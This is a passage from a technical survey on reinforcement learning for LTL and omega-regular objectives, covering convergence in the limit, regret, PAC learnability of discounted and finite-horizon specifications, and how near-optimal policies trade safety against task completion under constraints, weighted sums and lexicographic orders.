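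The proof compares deterministic memoryless policies. There are finitely many of these, so there is a positive gap Δ between the best average reward and the next best. As γ approaches 1, a policy's discounted reward multiplied by 1 − γ approaches its average reward. From some round on, this scaled reward is within Δ/4 of the average for every policy, so the best policies lead all others by at least Δ/2. Once the tolerance is small enough, a near-optimal policy for the discounted problem must be exactly optimal for the average. The expected number of failed rounds is at most the sum of the failure probabilities, which is about 1.64, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail.

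In the fast-or-slow example with p = 0.0001, the discount factor passes the required threshold at about round 90,000. Until then, the learner should prefer the fast action. The theorem guarantees that the learner eventually switches but does not bound when, and Le and colleagues ran no experiments.

Le and colleagues also settle the fourth open problem from Alur and colleagues by showing that a learner can reach optimal policies in the limit for every LTL and omega-regular objective. They prove that, with probability 1, every policy after some round is exactly optimal. This is stronger than convergence in value alone, which is how Palasamudram and colleagues describe the result.

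### Regret-free learning

A user may also care how good the policies are along the way. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2025), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, criticise purely asymptotic guarantees because they give no information about performance during learning. They measure the total shortfall over K episodes, called the regret:

R(K) = (V* − V(π₁)) + … + (V* − V(π_K)),

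where π_k is the policy for episode k. A learner is regret-free if R(K)/K tends to 0.

Their algorithm first handles tasks of the form "¬bad U goal". In each episode, the learner picks the model compatible with its data in which the goal is easiest to reach, and follows the best policy for that model. If it enters a bad state, it returns to the start and continues. The episode ends when it reaches the goal or a deadline H_k passes.

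The deadline in episode k is the smallest number of steps, greater than one, after which the optimistic model gives the agent at most a 1/√k chance of not having reached the goal, from every starting state. If the model predicts a 10% chance of success at each step, the deadline is 22 steps in episode 100 and 44 steps in episode 10,000. The deadline prevents the learner from waiting forever for an exit that doesn't exist, because the episode ends and its data make the next model less optimistic.

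An episode that misses its deadline adds at most 1 to the regret, and the number of such episodes grows roughly as √K. The regret from the other episodes grows at a similar rate, so the total is of order √K up to logarithmic factors.

For other LTL formulas, the learner must first identify the transition graph and its accepting end components. This requires a known lower bound on p_min, which the algorithm for "¬bad U goal" also takes as input. Majumdar and colleagues further assume a finite environment, a fixed initial state and the ability to reset. Their method therefore still requires knowledge of the environment.

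In return, a user can stop once the bound on the average regret is small. In a small grid, the algorithm converged in fewer episodes than the ω-PAC algorithm of Perez and colleagues. But the bound is very loose. With 10 states, two actions and δ = 0.1, its first term alone takes about 33 billion episodes to fall below 0.1 per episode, even if no deadline exceeds 100 steps.

Low average regret also doesn't mean that the latest policy is good. A learner could use an optimal policy with value 1 in most episodes but a policy with value 0 in every episode whose number is a perfect square. After a million episodes it has used the bad policy 1,000 times, so its average regret is only 0.001. The average keeps falling towards 0, even though the learner never stops using the bad policy. Convergence in the limit rules this out because it requires V(π_k) to be close to V* in every sufficiently late episode.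 It also implies that the average regret tends to 0, but it gives no rate.

### Guessing the smallest probability

Palasamudram and colleagues give an algorithm for reachability that learns without prior knowledge. It uses a PAC method that needs a lower bound on p_min, but it guesses the bound and keeps lowering the guess. At stage k, it sets the guess p_k, the tolerance ε_k and the failure probability δ_k all to 2⁻ᵏ. It then simulates N_k runs, adds them to its data, merges the end components it has found and outputs the best deterministic memoryless policy for the estimated model.

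The proof that this works has three steps.

Since p_min is positive, the guess 2⁻ᵏ eventually falls below it and stays below, which makes the guess valid. This happens at stage 7 if p_min is 0.01 and at stage 20 if it is one in a million. From then on, if each stage uses enough runs, its policy is ε_k-optimal with probability at least 1 − δ_k.

As with average rewards, there is a positive gap, ε_diff, between the best satisfaction probability of any deterministic memoryless policy and the next-best value. If the tolerance is smaller than this gap, every such policy that meets it is exactly optimal.

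Stage k may still fail with probability 2⁻ᵏ, but these probabilities have a finite sum. The Borel–Cantelli lemma therefore implies that, with probability 1, only finitely many stages fail, and every policy after the last failure is optimal. The lemma does not require the stages to be independent, which matters because they share data. A constant failure probability of 5% per stage would not be enough, since errors could then continue forever.

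In the fast-or-slow example with p = 0.01, the gap is 0.1, so the tolerance is small enough from stage 4 onward and the guess is valid from stage 7 onward. The chance of any wrong policy after stage 10 is then at most about 0.1%.

Other environments can have much smaller gaps. Palasamudram and colleagues prove a lower bound on ε_diff for environments with rational probabilities in which every policy eventually reaches a final state:

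(2D)^(−2|A||S|) · 2^(−2|S|),

where D is the largest common denominator of the probabilities for any one state and action. With 10 states, two actions and D = 10, this is about 10⁻⁵⁸. The tolerance falls below that number only at stage 193.

The number of runs per stage is an even bigger obstacle. The proof needs enough samples to control the error over some horizon r. At stage 7, with r equal to only ten steps, its formula already requires more than 10⁵⁰ samples of each relevant transition. Palasamudram and colleagues call the theoretical N_k "astronomically large." The program they tested instead uses a rule under which N_k grows with k² and with the number of states discovered, and it replaces the test for end components during a run with a heuristic, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

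### Results on benchmarks

Palasamudram and colleagues gave each run on their nine benchmarks one processor core and at most 36 hours. For five of the benchmarks, the table gives the stage at which policy quality levelled off and the number of samples used by then:

| Benchmark | States | Best probability | Learned policy | Stage | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token protocol (IJ 3) | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 55 |
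| Dining philosophers | 956 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 35,487 |
| Mutual exclusion (Rabin 3) | 27,766 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 453,868 |
| Pacman | 498 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 7 | 9,950,147 |
| Network access (CSMA 2-2) | 1,038 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 2 | 569,282,328 |

At stage 2, the guess for p_min and the tolerance are both 0.25, so even the full theoretical algorithm would guarantee little. The policies were still good, and on the mutual-exclusion benchmark the program had visited only 3.9% of the states. The number of states is a poor predictor of difficulty, since the network benchmark took over a thousand times as many samples as the mutual-exclusion benchmark, which has far more states.

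Chang and Bansal needed orders of magnitude fewer samples with Quasar, a version of Q-learning for reachability that has no discount factor and builds no model. It fixes the value of target states at 1 and of other final states at 0, then repeatedly moves each estimate towards the best estimate at the next state. It stores one value and one counter per state-action pair, whereas a full model can need an entry for every possible next state of each pair, or up to about 771 million entries per action for 27,766 states.

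Undiscounted Q-learning can fail when the agent can loop forever, so Chang and Bansal assume that the environment has no end components apart from its final states. Every run then ends with probability 1. To prove that the estimates converge, they weight each error by the expected time until the run ends, which takes the place of a discount factor in the proof.

They point out that merging end components turns any MDP into one of this kind. But a learner that doesn't know the transition graph doesn't know which components to merge. For a task such as "stay safe forever", the main difficulty is identifying where the agent can stay, and Quasar's theorem leaves that unsolved.

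### Knowing when to stop

A user eventually has to choose one policy to deploy. The convergence theorems guarantee that the learner stops producing bad policies after some point, but the learner can't determine whether it has reached that point.

No stopping rule can solve this without further assumptions. Suppose the agent can never leave g in the three-state example, and a learner stops within a million samples with probability 0.99. Now let the agent leave with probability p = 10⁻⁹ per step, as in M₁ or M₂. A million samples include an exit with probability at most 0.1%, so the learner almost always stops on the same data as before. Its policy can be good in only one of M₁ and M₂, so in at least one of them it stops with a bad policy nearly half the time. Any rule that is certain to stop eventually in every environment fails this way for some p.

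Palasamudram and colleagues reply in part that the stages at which the guess becomes valid and the policies become optimal are "simply analytical parameters", which the algorithm never needs as inputs. They add that someone who knew the relevant properties of the environment could predict when only optimal policies would remain, and that in their experiments this happened early. The algorithm can therefore run without this knowledge, but the reply doesn't help a user who lacks it decide whether the current policy is ready.

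In practice, both programs use stopping rules that can end learning too early. Palasamudram and colleagues stop when the interval around the optimal value no longer narrows by more than a chosen threshold. But the bounds can stay wide for many stages before they begin to converge, as on the philosophers benchmark, so the program also runs for a minimum number of stages. Quasar stops when no estimate changes by more than a threshold during an episode. Taken literally, this rule ends training after the first episode if that episode misses the target, because all the estimates start at 0 and remain there.

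The staged algorithm can still support a conditional certificate. If its lower and upper bounds at stage 20 are 0.02 apart, the user can conclude with high confidence that the policy is within 0.02 of the optimum, provided that every possible transition has a probability of at least about one in a million. The user needs this assumption to trust the policy at deployment, even though the algorithm didn't need it to learn.

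## The case for changing the specification to finite or discounted time

A designer who can't justify any assumption about the environment can still get a finite-sample guarantee by changing the task. Non-finitary formulas are unlearnable because an event can decide them no matter how late it happens. The designer can set a deadline after which nothing counts, or use discounting so that later events count for less. Finite data are enough to learn the new task, but an agent that does well on it may still fail the original one.

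### Objectives that depend mainly on how a run begins

An objective is any function that assigns a score to each infinite run. For example, an LTL formula assigns 1 to runs that satisfy it and 0 to the rest. Yang and colleagues proved in 2023 that an objective is PAC-learnable if it is uniformly continuous, meaning that for any tolerance there is a number H such that the first H steps of any run determine its score to within that tolerance. This is the standard definition of uniform continuity when the distance between two runs that agree on exactly their first L steps is 2^(−L).

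"F goal" is not uniformly continuous. For any horizon H, take one run that never reaches the goal and another that has the same first H steps but reaches the goal at the next one. Their scores are 0 and 1, so no H guarantees that runs with the same first H steps have scores within a tolerance below 1. "G safe" fails for the same reason, since a run that is always safe can share its first H steps with one that later becomes unsafe. LTL scores can only be 0 or 1, so two scores that differ by less than 1 are equal. An LTL formula is therefore uniformly continuous exactly when, for some fixed H, the first H steps determine whether it holds, which makes it finitary. The new theorem adds no learnable LTL formulas, but it also covers objectives with scores between 0 and 1.

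The proof turns the objective into a fixed-horizon reward problem:

1. Find the horizon H for a tolerance of ε/3.
2. Score each history of H steps as if the run continued in one arbitrary, fixed way. This changes no score by more than ε/3.
3. Treat every history of up to H steps as a state of a larger environment. Pay nothing before step H, and then pay the score from step 2.
4. Run an existing PAC algorithm for fixed-horizon rewards with a tolerance of ε/3.

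The policy loses at most ε/3 through step 4. The altered scores can add another 2ε/3 to the loss, because they may be too high for the chosen policy and too low for the best one. Yang and colleagues count only one of these errors and use ε/2 throughout, a slip that doesn't affect the theorem.

The number of samples doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, but it can be impractically large. With three states and two actions, there are about 10⁷⁰⁰ histories of 900 steps. Yang and colleagues dropped the requirement that the bound be polynomial, so "PAC-learnable" here means only that some finite number of samples is enough for all environments of a given size. A practical method needs an objective with more structure.

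So far the theorem assumes that the learner can obtain the exact score of an infinite run, which no computer can do in general. To remove this assumption, Yang and colleagues require a program that reads the run step by step and prints approximations of its score, the nth within 2^(−n). The program has read only finitely many steps when it prints each approximation, so the later steps can't change the score by much. The learner can compute H by running the program on every possible beginning of length 1, then 2, and so on, until the program no longer tries to read past the end of any of them. Every computable objective is therefore PAC-learnable with a bounded number of samples and computing steps.

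Uniform continuity is sufficient for learnability but not necessary. Yang and colleagues describe an objective that gives a score of 0 to the single run "abaabaaab…", in which the blocks of a's keep getting longer, and 1 to every other run. This objective is not continuous, because another run can match this one for any number of steps and then differ. But a memoryless policy in a finite environment produces exactly this run with probability 0, so a learner can return any memoryless policy without taking any samples. The example is artificial, and they conjecture that their condition covers most, if not all, of the PAC-learnable objectives in the literature.

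### How far ahead a discounted learner looks

Discounted reward is uniformly continuous, and its horizon is easy to calculate. If each reward is between 0 and 1, everything after the first H steps is worth at most

γ^H + γ^(H+1) + … = γ^H / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, this falls to 0.01 when 0.99^H = 0.0001, which gives H ≈ 917. Two runs that agree for 917 steps therefore have total rewards within 0.01 of each other, whatever happens later. H is called the effective horizon. If the designer rescales the rewards so that the largest possible total is 1 instead of 100, the runs need to agree for only 459 steps to stay within the same absolute error of 0.01.

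An agent that discounts the future less needs more data. At γ = 0.999, the first calculation gives 11,508 steps instead of 917. For finite environments with a fixed horizon H, the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the smallest possible number of samples is of order |S||A|H³/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. Increasing H from 917 to 11,508 steps therefore multiplies the number of samples by about 2,000.

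### Deadlines and finite runs

The simplest change is to add a deadline. "Reach the goal within 500 steps" and "stay safe for 500 steps" are finitary and therefore learnable. Researchers often write such tasks in LTL on finite traces (LTLf), which has the same operators as LTL but describes runs that end. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) argues that LTLf suits reinforcement learning because training episodes are finite.

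Some familiar formulas change their meaning when runs are finite. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, pointed out that "G F p" and "F G p" become equivalent. Both are true exactly when p holds at the last step. "G F p" requires that, at every step, p holds then or later. Nothing comes after the last step, so p must hold there, and if it does, the requirement is met at every earlier step too. "F G p" requires p to hold from some step until the end, so p must hold at the last step, and holding there is enough.

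Suppose a robot has to keep returning to a loading bay during a 1,000-step episode, and the designer writes this as "G F bay". Over a finite episode, this formula only requires the robot to be at the bay on the last step, so a robot that stays away for 999 steps and then arrives satisfies it, while one that visits every ten steps but is elsewhere at the end violates it. The designer would have to write something more specific, such as a visit in every block of 50 steps. Formulas like "G (request → F reply)", which requires a reply to every request before the run ends, keep a useful meaning.

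Learnability comes from the fixed deadline rather than from the finite runs. If an episode may last as long as it takes to reach the goal, "F goal" is still an ordinary reachability task, and no fixed number of samples is enough. *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that algorithms with PAC guarantees for ordinary environments keep those guarantees when the agent also receives its task as a finite automaton, but these environments include a discount factor, so the guarantee covers discounted reward rather than the probability that the automaton ever accepts.

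*Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) uses logics that can express the tasks lost by restricting specifications to finite runs. The designer writes a formula for finite runs and chooses how many beginnings of an infinite run must satisfy it, which covers the guarantee, safety, recurrence and persistence classes. These logics also simplify planning, because the solver can combine automata for finite words and avoid the difficult step of determinizing automata for infinite words. But the impossibility theorem applies to them again, since "some beginning reaches the goal" is the same task as "F goal".

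A deadline also doesn't remove the gap between reward and satisfaction. Adalat and Belardinelli reward the agent at every step according to how well the run so far satisfies the formula. In their experiments, these graded rewards always did at least as well as all-or-nothing ones, and in some environments they led to faster learning and greater task completion. For safety formulas, the reward drops to a fixed value, typically zero or negative, at the first violation and stays there until the episode ends. If that value is 0 and each safe step earns 1, an agent that becomes unsafe at step 490 of 500 loses only about 2% of the reward. A large penalty would prevent this, but the designer would have to choose its size by hand.

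### Reward machines and operators that expire

A discounted reward machine can express tasks that depend on the past and still be learnable. Yang and colleagues prove this with the same calculation as for ordinary discounted reward, since the discounted rewards after step H add up to at most γ^H/(1 − γ) times the largest single reward. The learner also doesn't need to store whole histories, because standard discounted algorithms work on the product of the machine and the environment.

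The designer still has to invent the rewards. Littman and colleagues wanted to keep writing formulas instead, so they made the temporal operators expire at random. In their geometric LTL, an operator expires with probability θ at each step, so at θ = 0.01 it lasts 100 steps on average. "Always safe" means that the agent must stay safe until the operator expires, and "eventually goal" means that it must reach the goal before then.

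Expiry removes the extreme sensitivity of "G safe". If an agent slips into an unsafe state with probability η per step, it outlasts the operator with probability

θ / (θ + η − θη).

At θ = 0.01, a slip probability of one in a million lowers the discounted formula's score from 1 to about 0.9999, so a small error in the learner's model has only a small effect on the score. In the undiscounted formula, the same slip probability lowers the satisfaction probability from 1 to 0.

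Littman and colleagues translate each formula into a small MDP whose random transitions represent expiry, and combine it with the environment. In one example, an agent on a 25-cell grid had to reach a red cell without touching blue, then reach a green cell. The combined problem had 98 states. The optimal policy walked around a blue wall to reach red, then straight through the wall to green, because the ban on blue no longer applied. Littman and colleagues note that such policies tend to favor quick success, since the operators may expire at each extra step.

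Yang and colleagues later gave geometric LTL a formal semantics and proved that it is PAC-learnable. If all the operators in a formula expire at the same step, nothing after that step can affect the result, so the horizon must be long enough that such a step almost certainly occurs within it. With θ = 0.01 and a tolerance of 0.01, the proof gives a horizon of 459 steps for one operator, about 46,000 for two, and about 4.6 million for three. These are upper bounds, but they show how quickly a guarantee for a nested formula can become impractical.

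### Discounted LTL

A logic can also score a run higher the sooner good things happen and the later bad things happen, instead of making operators expire. *Discounting in LTL* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2014) introduced such a logic to describe the quality of hardware and software. Under a deadline of 50 steps, a reply at step 50 is a success and a reply at step 51 is a failure, although the two are almost equally good. With discounting, the score falls gradually as the wait grows.

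Their logic also allows undiscounted operators in the same formula, which makes some tasks unlearnable again. For example, a designer could combine an ordinary "always" with a discounted "eventually" to require a prompt reply to every request. One unanswered request after a billion steps would lower the score from a high value to 0. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, therefore discount every temporal operator by a factor λ below 1. With steps counted from 0, runs receive the following scores:

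| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| F_λ p | λⁿ if p first holds at step n, and 0 if it never holds |
| G_λ p | 1 − λⁿ if p first fails at step n, and 1 if it never fails |
| F_λ₁ G_λ₂ p | The best value of λ₁ⁿ(1 − λ₂ᵐ) over all stretches of m steps, starting at step n, in which p holds |

"Not" turns a score v into 1 − v, "and" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher. For a single "always" or "eventually", the result is the same as in geometric LTL with θ = 1 − λ.

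Alur and colleagues prove that discounted LTL is PAC-learnable. If λ_max is the largest discount factor in the formula, two runs that agree up to step T have scores within ε of each other once

T ≥ log ε / log λ_max.

For λ_max = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, T is 459. The learner then solves a T-step problem in which each state also contains the history of labels. Even with one atomic proposition, there are about 10¹³⁸ such histories, so this algorithm too shows only that learning is possible in principle.

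Optimal policies for discounted LTL may need unlimited memory. In Alur and colleagues' example, the agent waits in a state for a random time k₀, moves to a state where p₁ holds, stays there for as long as it chooses, and then moves permanently to a state where p₂ holds. The formula is "F_λ₁ G_λ₂ p₁ and F_λ₂ p₂", with λ₁ below λ₂. A longer stay in the middle state raises the score of the first part but lowers that of the second. The total is the lower of the two scores, so the agent should leave when they are about equal. With λ₁ = 0.9 and λ₂ = 0.99, it should stay about 127 steps after a wait of 10, and about 475 after a wait of 50. The random wait can be arbitrarily long, so no finite memory can record it in every case.

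This matters less for a learner that only has to be near-optimal. After a wait of 50 steps, no run can score more than 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, so the agent loses almost nothing if it stops counting. For every ε > 0, some finite-memory policy is ε-optimal. Finding an exactly optimal policy is harder, and Alur and colleagues' comparison shows an odd reversal between LTL and its discounted version:

| Specification | Memory for an optimal policy | Known environment | PAC learning |
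|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | Finite | Algorithms exist | Impossible |
| Discounted LTL | Can be infinite | Open in 2023 | Possible |
| Discounted LTL with one shared factor | Finite | Algorithms exist | Possible |
| Discounted reward machines | Finite | Algorithms exist | Possible |

The third row is the most useful in practice. If all the operators share one discount factor, Alur and colleagues can translate the formula into a reward machine whose total discounted reward equals the formula's score on every run. They build the machine from the parts of the formula:

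- **p:** If p holds at the first step, pay 1 − λ at every step forever, for a discounted total of 1. Otherwise pay nothing.
- **Not:** Replace every reward c with (1 − λ) − c.
- **Next:** Wait one step without reward, then start the machine for the inner formula.
- **Or:** Run both machines and pay so that the total always matches the higher of their two totals.
- **Eventually:** Treat "F φ" as "φ now, or φ at the next step, or φ at the one after that", and start a new copy of the machine for φ at each step.

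The "until" operator uses similar bookkeeping, with a minimum inside a maximum.

The machine has to store how far each copy is behind the leader, which makes it hard to keep the number of states finite. After n steps, no copy can gain more than another λⁿ, so the machine drops any copy that is at least that far behind, since it can never overtake the leader. The machine stores each gap divided by λⁿ. If a gap stays the same size, its stored value grows at every step until the machine can drop the trailing copy. If the operators had different discount factors, there would be no single λⁿ to divide by.

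A designer can therefore write a formula, translate it once without knowing the environment, and use any algorithm for discounted reward. In every environment, a policy within ε of the best reward is also within ε of the best score.

### What the new specification lets through

A high score in discounted time can hide certain failure in the original task. Suppose an agent can either wait in a state that is always safe or work in a state from which it leaks into an unsafe one with probability 0.0001 per step. Under "G_λ safe" with λ = 0.99, waiting scores 1. Working scores

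(1 − λ) / (1 − λ + 0.0001λ) = 0.01 / 0.010099 ≈ 0.990.

A learner with a tolerance of 0.01 may therefore return the policy of working forever, which violates "G safe" with probability 1, after 10,000 steps on average.

Raising the discount factor makes this particular leak visible, but the learner then has to look further ahead. The middle column gives the horizon for an error of 0.01 in the score:

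| λ | Horizon in steps | Score of the leaking action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 459 | 0.990 |
| 0.999 | 4,603 | 0.909 |
| 0.9999 | 46,050 | 0.500 |
| 0.99999 | 460,515 | 0.091 |

However large the designer makes λ, a sufficiently small leak still scores above 0.99.

Even a policy that is optimal for the discounted objective can be wrong for the original task. Suppose that, instead of waiting, the agent can go through a door that fails immediately with probability 0.02 and otherwise leads to permanent safety. The door satisfies "G safe" with probability 0.98, while the leaking action satisfies it with probability 0. But at λ = 0.99 the door scores only about 0.980, because an immediate failure scores almost nothing. Leaking scores higher, so the optimal policy is to leak. Kazemi and colleagues write that discounting "prioritizes the transient response of the system", meaning what happens early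 in the run.

Discounting can also produce the wrong ranking on persistence tasks. With both discount factors at 0.99, a pendulum scores 0.52 if it swings up at step 50, stays up for 200 steps and then falls permanently. It scores only 0.37 if it swings up at step 100 and never falls, even though only the second run satisfies "F G up".

### When late failures matter less

One reply is that the original formula was too strict, because no system runs forever. A robot that works for 100 steps and is then scrapped has about a 1% chance of suffering the leak, and its owner may not care what would have happened at step 10,000. At λ = 0.99, the discounted version gives about 0.99999 to a brake that fails once in ten million uses and 0.02 to one that fails every second time, while "G safe" gives both 0.

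The reply works best when the discount factor describes the deployment. If the deployment ends after each step with probability 1 − λ, the score of "G_λ safe" is exactly the probability that no violation occurs before the end. At λ = 0.99, the deployment lasts 100 steps on average, which is ten seconds for a robot that makes ten decisions per second. For the same robot, the average time to failure of 10,000 steps is less than 17 minutes. For a ten-hour shift of 360,000 steps, λ must be about 0.999997. Common settings such as 0.99 are therefore far too low for many physical systems, even though their deployments are finite.

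If the length of the deployment is known, a fixed deadline is usually easier to defend for safety. A violation at the last step then counts as much as one at the first, and the score is the probability of getting through the whole period safely. With a deadline of 10,000 steps, the leaking action succeeds only 37% of the time, so a learner with a tolerance of 0.01 could not choose it over waiting. But nothing after the deadline affects the score, so the agent may finish in a position where a crash is unavoidable. That is acceptable only if someone takes over or the system shuts down safely in time.

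Risk also accumulates across short deployments. A 100-step mission with the leaking action fails about 1% of the time, but the chance of at least one failure in a series of 100 such missions is 63%. Someone responsible for the whole series needs a horizon that covers all of it, or a much smaller failure tolerance for each mission.

The reply fails altogether when a late violation does as much harm as an early one and the system has no planned end. A controller for a dam or a chemical store may run for decades, and people nearby gain little from a policy that only postpones the accident. A designer can choose a horizon of several decades, which makes the task finitary and learnable in principle. But at ten decisions per second, thirty years is about 9.5 billion steps, and the standard number of samples grows with the cube of the horizon.

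## What near-optimality says about safety

Suppose learning has succeeded, and the policy's probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The formula here is the one the designer wrote, not a discounted substitute like the one that allowed the leaking action. The policy's safety then depends on how the designer combined the safety requirement with the task.

### One formula for safety and the task

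The simplest way is to join the two with "and", as in "G safe ∧ F done". A run can become unsafe, stay safe without ever finishing, or stay safe and finish. Only the last outcome satisfies the formula, and the three probabilities add up to 1, so

P(unsafe) ≤ 1 − V(π) ≤ 1 − V* + ε.

If some policy completes the task safely with certainty, V* is 1 and a 0.01-optimal policy is unsafe in at most 1% of runs. For harder tasks the bound is much weaker, because the formula does not distinguish unsafe runs from runs that are safe but incomplete.

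Suppose a cautious policy finishes safely with probability 0.70 and otherwise stops harmlessly, while a reckless one finishes safely with probability 0.69 and is otherwise unsafe. If 0.70 is the best achievable value, the reckless policy is 0.01-optimal, but it is unsafe with probability 0.31, the maximum the bound allows, compared with zero for the cautious policy.

Learning more accurately does little to improve safety. Even at ε = 0, the learner may return a reckless policy that finishes with probability 0.70 and is unsafe in all other runs. If that policy finished with probability 0.71, a perfect learner would return it instead of the cautious one. Palasamudram and colleagues prove that a small enough tolerance leaves only exactly optimal policies, but in this example an exactly optimal policy can still be unsafe.

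How far an ε-optimal policy can fall short of the safest policy depends on why V* is low. Let S* be the highest probability of staying safe that any policy achieves. An ε-optimal policy stays safe with probability at least V* − ε, so it falls short of S* by at most S* − V* + ε. In a dangerous environment with S* = 0.72 and V* = 0.70, a 0.01-optimal policy is at most 0.03 less safe than the safest one. In the example above, the agent could stay perfectly safe by doing nothing, so S* is 1 and the shortfall can be 0.31.

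The failure probability δ also adds to the risk of an unsafe run. With V* = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, training may fail to produce an ε-optimal policy in 5% of cases, and the resulting policy may then be unsafe in every run. Over training and deployment together, the chance of an unsafe run can be almost 6%, most of it from δ. Lowering δ usually takes few extra samples, because many sample bounds grow only with log(1/δ).

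### Safety as a constraint

The designer can instead ask for the highest probability of finishing among policies that stay safe with probability at least q. Wagner and colleagues call this constrained reach-avoid. In their definition, an ε-optimal policy stays safe with probability at least q − ε, and its probability of finishing is within ε of the best that any policy meeting the full requirement can achieve. Hence

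P(unsafe) ≤ 1 − q + ε,

however hard the task is. With q = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the reckless policy is ruled out.

The tolerance ε has to be small compared with 1 − q. A designer who asks for a safety probability of q = 0.999999 and accepts ε = 0.01 gets a guarantee of only 0.989999. The designer can set a stricter tolerance for safety than for the task. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) makes this point for constraints on discounted reward.

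A near-optimal policy can be held to one of two safety standards. Under relaxed feasibility, the policy may miss the safety threshold by up to ε. Under strict feasibility, it must meet the threshold, though its task performance may be up to ε below the optimum. To achieve strict feasibility, the learner solves its estimated model with a slightly higher threshold, so that estimation errors do not push the policy below the actual threshold.

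The size of this margin depends on the Slater constant κ, the amount by which the safest policy's probability of staying safe exceeds the threshold q. Suppose q is 0.95 and the safest policy achieves 0.99, so κ = 0.04. The learner can gain a margin Δ by using the safest policy in a fraction Δ/κ of runs and the best permitted policy in the rest. This may lower the probability of finishing by as much as Δ/κ. Keeping that loss within ε = 0.01 limits the margin to εκ = 0.0004. The learner must therefore estimate safety to within about 0.0004 instead of 0.01, which takes about 625 times as many samples.

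Vaswani and colleagues prove that this cost is unavoidable in the worst case. With a generative model, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the two standards require

- **relaxed:** |S||A| / ((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, as many as without a constraint;
- **strict:** |S||A| / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²κ²) samples.

Here κ is measured in units of discounted reward, which can total as much as 1/(1 − γ). If we rescale rewards so that the largest total is 1, strict feasibility multiplies the number of samples needed by 1/κ².

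Later work finds the same pattern in other settings. For tasks with a horizon of H steps, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives bounds of |S||A|H³/ε² samples for relaxed feasibility and |S||A|H⁵/(ε²κ²) for strict feasibility, without a generative model. With several constraints, the learner raises every threshold, as in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025), so a single policy must exceed all of them at once.

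*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) has the result closest to an infinite-horizon safety specification, and its bound for strict feasibility also contains the factor 1/(ε²κ²). Average rewards can express safety exactly, so Wagner and colleagues use a result of this kind to get their guarantee up to ε, but they leave exact feasibility to future work.

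A probability cannot exceed 1, so the slack κ is at most 1 − q. On the rescaled measure, strict feasibility therefore multiplies the sample bound by at least 10,000 at q = 0.99 and by at least a million at q = 0.999. At q = 1, the slack is zero, so the learner has no higher threshold to use. More accurate probability estimates can then bring the guarantee closer to 1 but cannot make it reach 1.

### When the best policy is a lottery

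For a single formula, a deterministic memoryless policy on the product MDP is enough, but it may not be when there is also a constraint. In an example from Wagner and colleagues, an agent starts in a safe state and can stay or leave. If it leaves, it reaches either the target or an unsafe state, each with probability ½. The designer requires a safety probability of at least 0.9.

The best solution is to leave in exactly 20% of runs, so that the agent reaches the target in 10% and becomes unsafe in 10%. No policy that depends only on the current state can do this. Such a policy either never leaves, and so never reaches the target, or leaves with a fixed positive probability per step, in which case it eventually leaves with probability 1 and is unsafe half the time. The agent has to choose at random once, before the run begins, between "always stay" with probability 0.8 and "leave" with probability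 0.2.

An engineer who implements this as "leave with probability 0.2 at each step" lowers the safety probability from 0.9 to 0.5, although the numbers in the code look right. The constraint also holds only on average over the draw. Once the agent has drawn "leave", its chance of becoming unsafe is 50%, and an operator who sees the draw knows this in advance. The algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues also returns a mixture of all the policies it computes. Its guarantee covers the mixture as a whole and does not apply to each policy in it.

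### Weighted sums

Safety and the task can also be separate objectives whose satisfaction probabilities the learner adds up with weights. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective ω-Regular Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with two biased coins. At each flip, the first shows heads with probability 1/12 and the second with probability 1/4. The agent chooses how often to flip both, up to four times. The safety objective is that the first coin never shows heads, and the task is that the second coin eventually does. (The agent can also set both coins to heads, which completes the task but always violates safety.)

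With a weight of 0.7 on safety and 0.3 on the task, the possible numbers of flips compare as follows:

| Flips | Safety | Task | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.717 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.719 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.713 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.699 |

Two flips are optimal, and Q-learning found that policy in their experiments. But a learner with a tolerance of 0.01 may return a policy with one, two or three flips, with safety anywhere from 0.92 to 0.77. Near the optimum, a gain on the task nearly offsets a loss of safety, so the sum of the two barely changes.

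A large weight on safety limits the exchange. If safety has weight w and the task has weight 1, the safest policy has a total of at least wS*. An ε-optimal policy has at least wS* − ε, of which the task contributes at most 1, so

P(safe) ≥ S* − (1 + ε)/w.

With w = 100 and ε = 1, the policy is at most 0.02 less safe than the safest one, whatever V* is. But a tolerance of 1 is as large as the entire value of the task, so a learner that does nothing may also count as near-optimal. To rule that out, the learner has to estimate a total of up to 101 with an error of less than 1.

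### Lexicographic orders

A lexicographic order ranks the objectives instead of weighting them. The learner maximizes the probability of satisfying the first objective, then uses the second only to choose among policies that tie on the first, and so on. The order alone can determine how safe an optimal policy is. In a grid example from Hahn and colleagues, a robot moves one or two cells at a time with equal probability. Its objectives are to patrol certain cells forever, avoid danger and reach a charger.

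| Order of priority | Patrols | Avoids danger | Reaches charger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol, safety, charger | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Safety, patrol, charger | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
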